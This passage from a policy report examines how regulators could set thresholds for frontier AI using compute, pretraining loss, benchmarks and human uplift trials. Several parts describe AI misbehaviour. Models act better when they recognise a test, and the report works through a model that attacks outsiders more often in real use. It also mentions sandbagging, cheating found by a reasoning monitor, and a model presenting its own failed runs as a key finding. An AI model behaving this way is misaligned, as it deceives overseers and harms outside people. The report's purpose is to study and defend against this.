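Training after pretraining weakens the link further. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A full count of training compute would include reinforcement learning, but not the reasoning o3 does before it answers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers adopted reasoning models, and that several changes happened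 together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it can still be a reasonable way to choose which models to examine. If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Leaving a dangerous model untested because it falls below the threshold is a more serious mistake, and it becomes more likely every year that the threshold stays the same.

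### How quickly a fixed limit ages

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use this figure, which he also calls perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits and would not cross one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

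METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If a legislature had set a limit 0.1 below the lowest loss at the time, developers would have reached it in four and a half years at the old pace but would reach it in less than eight months at the new one, so a law reviewed every three years would be out of date well before its first review.

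The new pace is estimated from only a few models and less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code was small. Since the sample is all code, OpenAI could also have lowered the loss by adding code to the training data, without improving the model at much else.

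The speed-up may also have a more ordinary explanation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall is partly a company catching up, and it should slow when the backlog is used up. Under either explanation, a regulator who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong.

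OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute, which would also be useful to anyone setting a compute threshold. A count of training operations would reflect the fall in loss if OpenAI achieved it mainly by using more chips, but would miss much of the improvement if OpenAI found more efficient methods.

Loss also does not always match other measures of progress. According to Mowshowitz, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend, but two indexes that combine many tests did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*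 (2026)).

Average loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second appears worse. A regulator can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. The regulator would also need a secret sample of text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with rivals.

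A limit on loss would also change what developers do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Two of them, in Lorica's summary, are that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

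Legislators who want a compute threshold to cover only the most advanced models should raise it as companies build larger ones, but if they want it to cover every model with some dangerous ability, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. After six years at Patel and Han's rate, the lower threshold would cover a model that took about $310,000 of chip time, at the prices used earlier for the distilled model. Many universities could afford that, so a rule meant for a few large companies would gradually apply to much smaller organizations too.

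### What a test score measures

Capability evaluations avoid the problem of efficiency, because their results don't depend on how the developer produced the skill. They have to meet a different standard, construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A multiple-choice exam in virology, for example, measures whether a model can pick out correct statements about viruses. A regulator who uses it to estimate how much the model would help an attacker assumes that the rest of the work, such as keeping cells alive or noticing a contaminated sample, depends on the same knowledge.

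*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract qualities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", that lack a clear, agreed definition. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference from chance. The reviewers recommend that designers define the quality being measured, choose tasks that represent it, and report the uncertainty in the results. A law that relies on a benchmark could require all three of these modest steps.

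Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has begun auditing individual benchmarks and published reviews of eight in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four. Eight reviews are too few to show much about benchmarks in general, but an official who had picked one of these benchmarks for a regulation would probably have picked one that Epoch found flawed or could not judge.

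Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't show whether its successor is slightly better or ten times better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) accordingly warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

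### Near-tied models on different tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score. A law covering models that score at least 75% would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra only if it used the adapted setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The choice of setup therefore also determines which company's model is more heavily regulated.

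The right test setup depends on the purpose of the rule. A standard setup allows fair comparison between companies, while an adapted one better shows what a determined user could get from the model, which is usually what matters for a dangerous skill.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which should make it less sensitive to the quirks of any single test. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart's newsletter puts it at 166, presumably because Epoch recalculates the scores as new results come in. A legal limit of 165 would have exempted the model under Lee's figure and covered it under the newsletter's, even though Anthropic hadn't changed the model. The overall number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1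 on the index and in mathematics, but behind it in software engineering.

The two companies' next models roughly tied on this index. Epoch also gave them and four other models realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and had people grade the results against its standard for employees. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard, with Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), however, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite its weakness in software engineering.

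| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% | – |
| Epoch's index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's work tasks, graded by hand | 65% | 82% |
| GDPx | First overall | Behind GPT-6.2 Astra |

Some of these differences may be noise. In Epoch's October round, each model attempted each of the 11 tasks only once, so one or two lucky results could shift an average by several points. The hand-graded work is still informative because the graders could see how the models failed. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*).

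They point out that work with a score of 65% is still failed work, which an employer would reject or send back. How much such work helps someone cause harm depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can't spot the mistakes may get nothing from it, while an expert who can correct them may save weeks. A limit on the score doesn't account for this difference.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

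*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, describes a randomised trial that directly tested whether language models help inexperienced people with biology. From June to August 2025, 153 participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models and the other had only the ordinary internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

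In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference isn't statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the models' effect is very uncertain. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's. The models might have made success about a fifth as likely or almost three times as likely.

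The results for the separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant either. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

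The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge uplift from the models of mid-2025 and weak evidence of a small one. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Laboratory trials of that size are slow and expensive, and a developer would probably have released several new models before the results came out.

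The age of the models is the most serious limit on what regulators can learn from the trial now. The participants used systems that are about 16 months old, and models have improved a great deal since. People have also had more practice in getting useful answers from them. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the novices worked with safe substitutes in a proper laboratory and did not have to obtain materials without attracting attention.

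A regulator who relied on written test scores would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found. Models had already matched a top team of virologists at solving written laboratory problems, yet novices with access to such models did about as well in the laboratory as novices without them. Either the written test left out much of what makes the work difficult, or the novices didn't know what to ask the models.

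Companies have had to set biological thresholds despite this uncertainty. Anthropic uses a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Treating a model as if it had reached a threshold is a sensible response to weak evidence, as long as the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm.

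Evidence about hacking is more plentiful but harder to interpret. Epoch found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June (linked in Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 October 2026). Models' scores on hacking tests rose over roughly the same period, so if harm simply tracked capability, incidents should have risen too. But four months is a short time, companies often discover break-ins long after they happen, and defenders were using the same models to repair their software.

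### Teaching to the test

A score can also stop predicting harm because people start to care about it. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that developers sometimes train their models for a benchmark, like a school that prepares its pupils for the SAT and raises their scores more than their knowledge. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the developer may not even intend it, since test questions often end up in the web pages that models learn from.

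In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Construct validity was sound in that case, since nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs and the laboratories measured them accurately. A regulator can therefore choose the right property, measure it well, and still learn almost nothing about what happens outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

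The equivalent for a language model would be to examine samples of its real work, with users' personal details removed, and compare the results with those from the official test. Only a developer that keeps its model on its own servers could provide such samples.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model might learn something similar to what Volkswagen's engineers programmed deliberately, without anyone intending it. If training rewards good conduct mostly in situations that look like tests, the model can learn to behave well specifically in those situations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this possible.

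In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and records of past work came from a test or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not yet as well as people. Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models acted deceptively less often when their reasoning mentioned being tested, and gave evidence that this awareness was partly the cause.

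The size of the effect is still unclear from the 2026 results. Newer Claude models attacked less when AISI replayed its July incident, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about what caused the improvement.

A small calculation shows why it matters for a legal limit. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10% of the runs it takes for real work and 1% of those it takes for tests. It correctly recognises 80% of tests, and it mistakes 10% of real work for a test. The testers would observe a rate of

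0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

while the rate in real use would be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

The model would pass a test with a limit of 5%, though its real rate is almost twice that. More runs would not help, because they would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which another AI reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating on the tasks. This approach works only while models write out the considerations that affect their behaviour, and training could easily discourage them from doing so.

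### What approval regulation takes for granted

Some people want a regulator to approve each powerful model before release, as the FDA approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They examine the conditions this system needs to work.

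Drug testers mostly know what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have developed standard measurements of liver damage and ways to estimate how often it occurs. Side effects usually appear often enough in a trial for statistics to be useful. The regulator also knows what the product is (a particular molecule), who makes it, and when a trial takes place. Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine on any scale.

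General-purpose models meet few of these conditions. Other companies can fine-tune a model after approval, so the product is hard to define. Nobody has a list of a model's side effects as complete as the list of drug side effects on the liver, and an engineered epidemic won't show up in a trial. A developer can also test a model privately and not report the results. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that copying drug approval directly would fit AI badly, though they think better testing methods and experience with other rules could help.

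Two features of drug approval do carry over to AI. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a regulator could keep track of them. Approval also gives a firm a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to keep the regulator's trust, because most of its future profit depends on products it hasn't released yet. AI companies depend on new models at least as much as drug companies depend on new drugs.

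### Making the measurements harder to fool

A regulator can use several indicators together. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of dangerous models, and failing any one test leads to closer examination. If the tests' errors are independent, only 0.8% of dangerous models pass all three. If the tests rely on similar written questions, they will tend to miss the same models, and the figure could be close to 20%. The best combination would therefore include measurements with different weaknesses, such as training compute, a hacking exercise and a trial with human participants. Extra tests also flag more harmless models. If each wrongly flags 10% of them, three independent tests together flag 27%.

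Outside testers make gaming harder, because a developer can't train for a test it has never seen. They also have less reason to choose a flattering setup. The public still can't easily check their conclusions if the company controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR at least had the right to disclose the removal. A government regulator could go further by reading all the evidence and publishing only its judgement, as bank supervisors often do.

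Legislators could let an agency revise thresholds, which the European Commission can already do but California's agencies can't. Frequent revision would make planning harder for companies, which need to know the rules before they start training runs that last for months. As a compromise, the agency could publish a schedule in advance and make early changes only if a named measure, such as the loss trend, departs from the forecast by a set amount.

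*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with principles, which are less precise than rules. A principle might state only that a model should be safe and secure, while a rule would specify the exact test protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but companies are less sure what they require and officials need more skill to enforce them. The paper recommends combining the initial principles with close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and moving towards specific rules over time.

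This advice rests on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that companies are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions should want more rules from the start. They still seem reasonable for biology, where the best trial has not ruled out a nearly threefold uplift. They seem weaker for security, since officials could already specify how a company must protect its model weights. The appropriate mix of detailed rules and regulators' judgment can therefore vary between requirements in the same law.

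### Risk estimates depend on the same numbers

None of this favours regulating by risk scenario over regulating by model properties, because a risk estimate needs to include how much the model helps, and analysts get that figure from tests. The SaferAI project that modelled cybercrime, for example, used two hacking benchmarks to estimate AI's effect. If models recognise those tests or reach the maximum score, the error passes into the estimated losses, where the many other assumptions make it harder to see.

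Northmoor's safety case would have this problem. Suppose a trial of Kestrel with would-be hackers produced the same pooled result as the biology trial, an uplift of 1.4 with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Without AI, the attacks on hospitals cost $50 million a year, so the added loss is

$50 million × (uplift − 1)

The best estimate is an added loss of $20 million a year, with an interval from a saving of $13 million to an added loss of $81 million. The legislature's limit was $40 million, so the trial can't establish whether Kestrel meets it without safeguards. With safeguards that stop 70% of attackers, the top of the interval falls to $24 million, which is below the limit. Northmoor would still have to show that the safeguards stop 70% of attackers in real use, not just 70% of the people it hired to test them.
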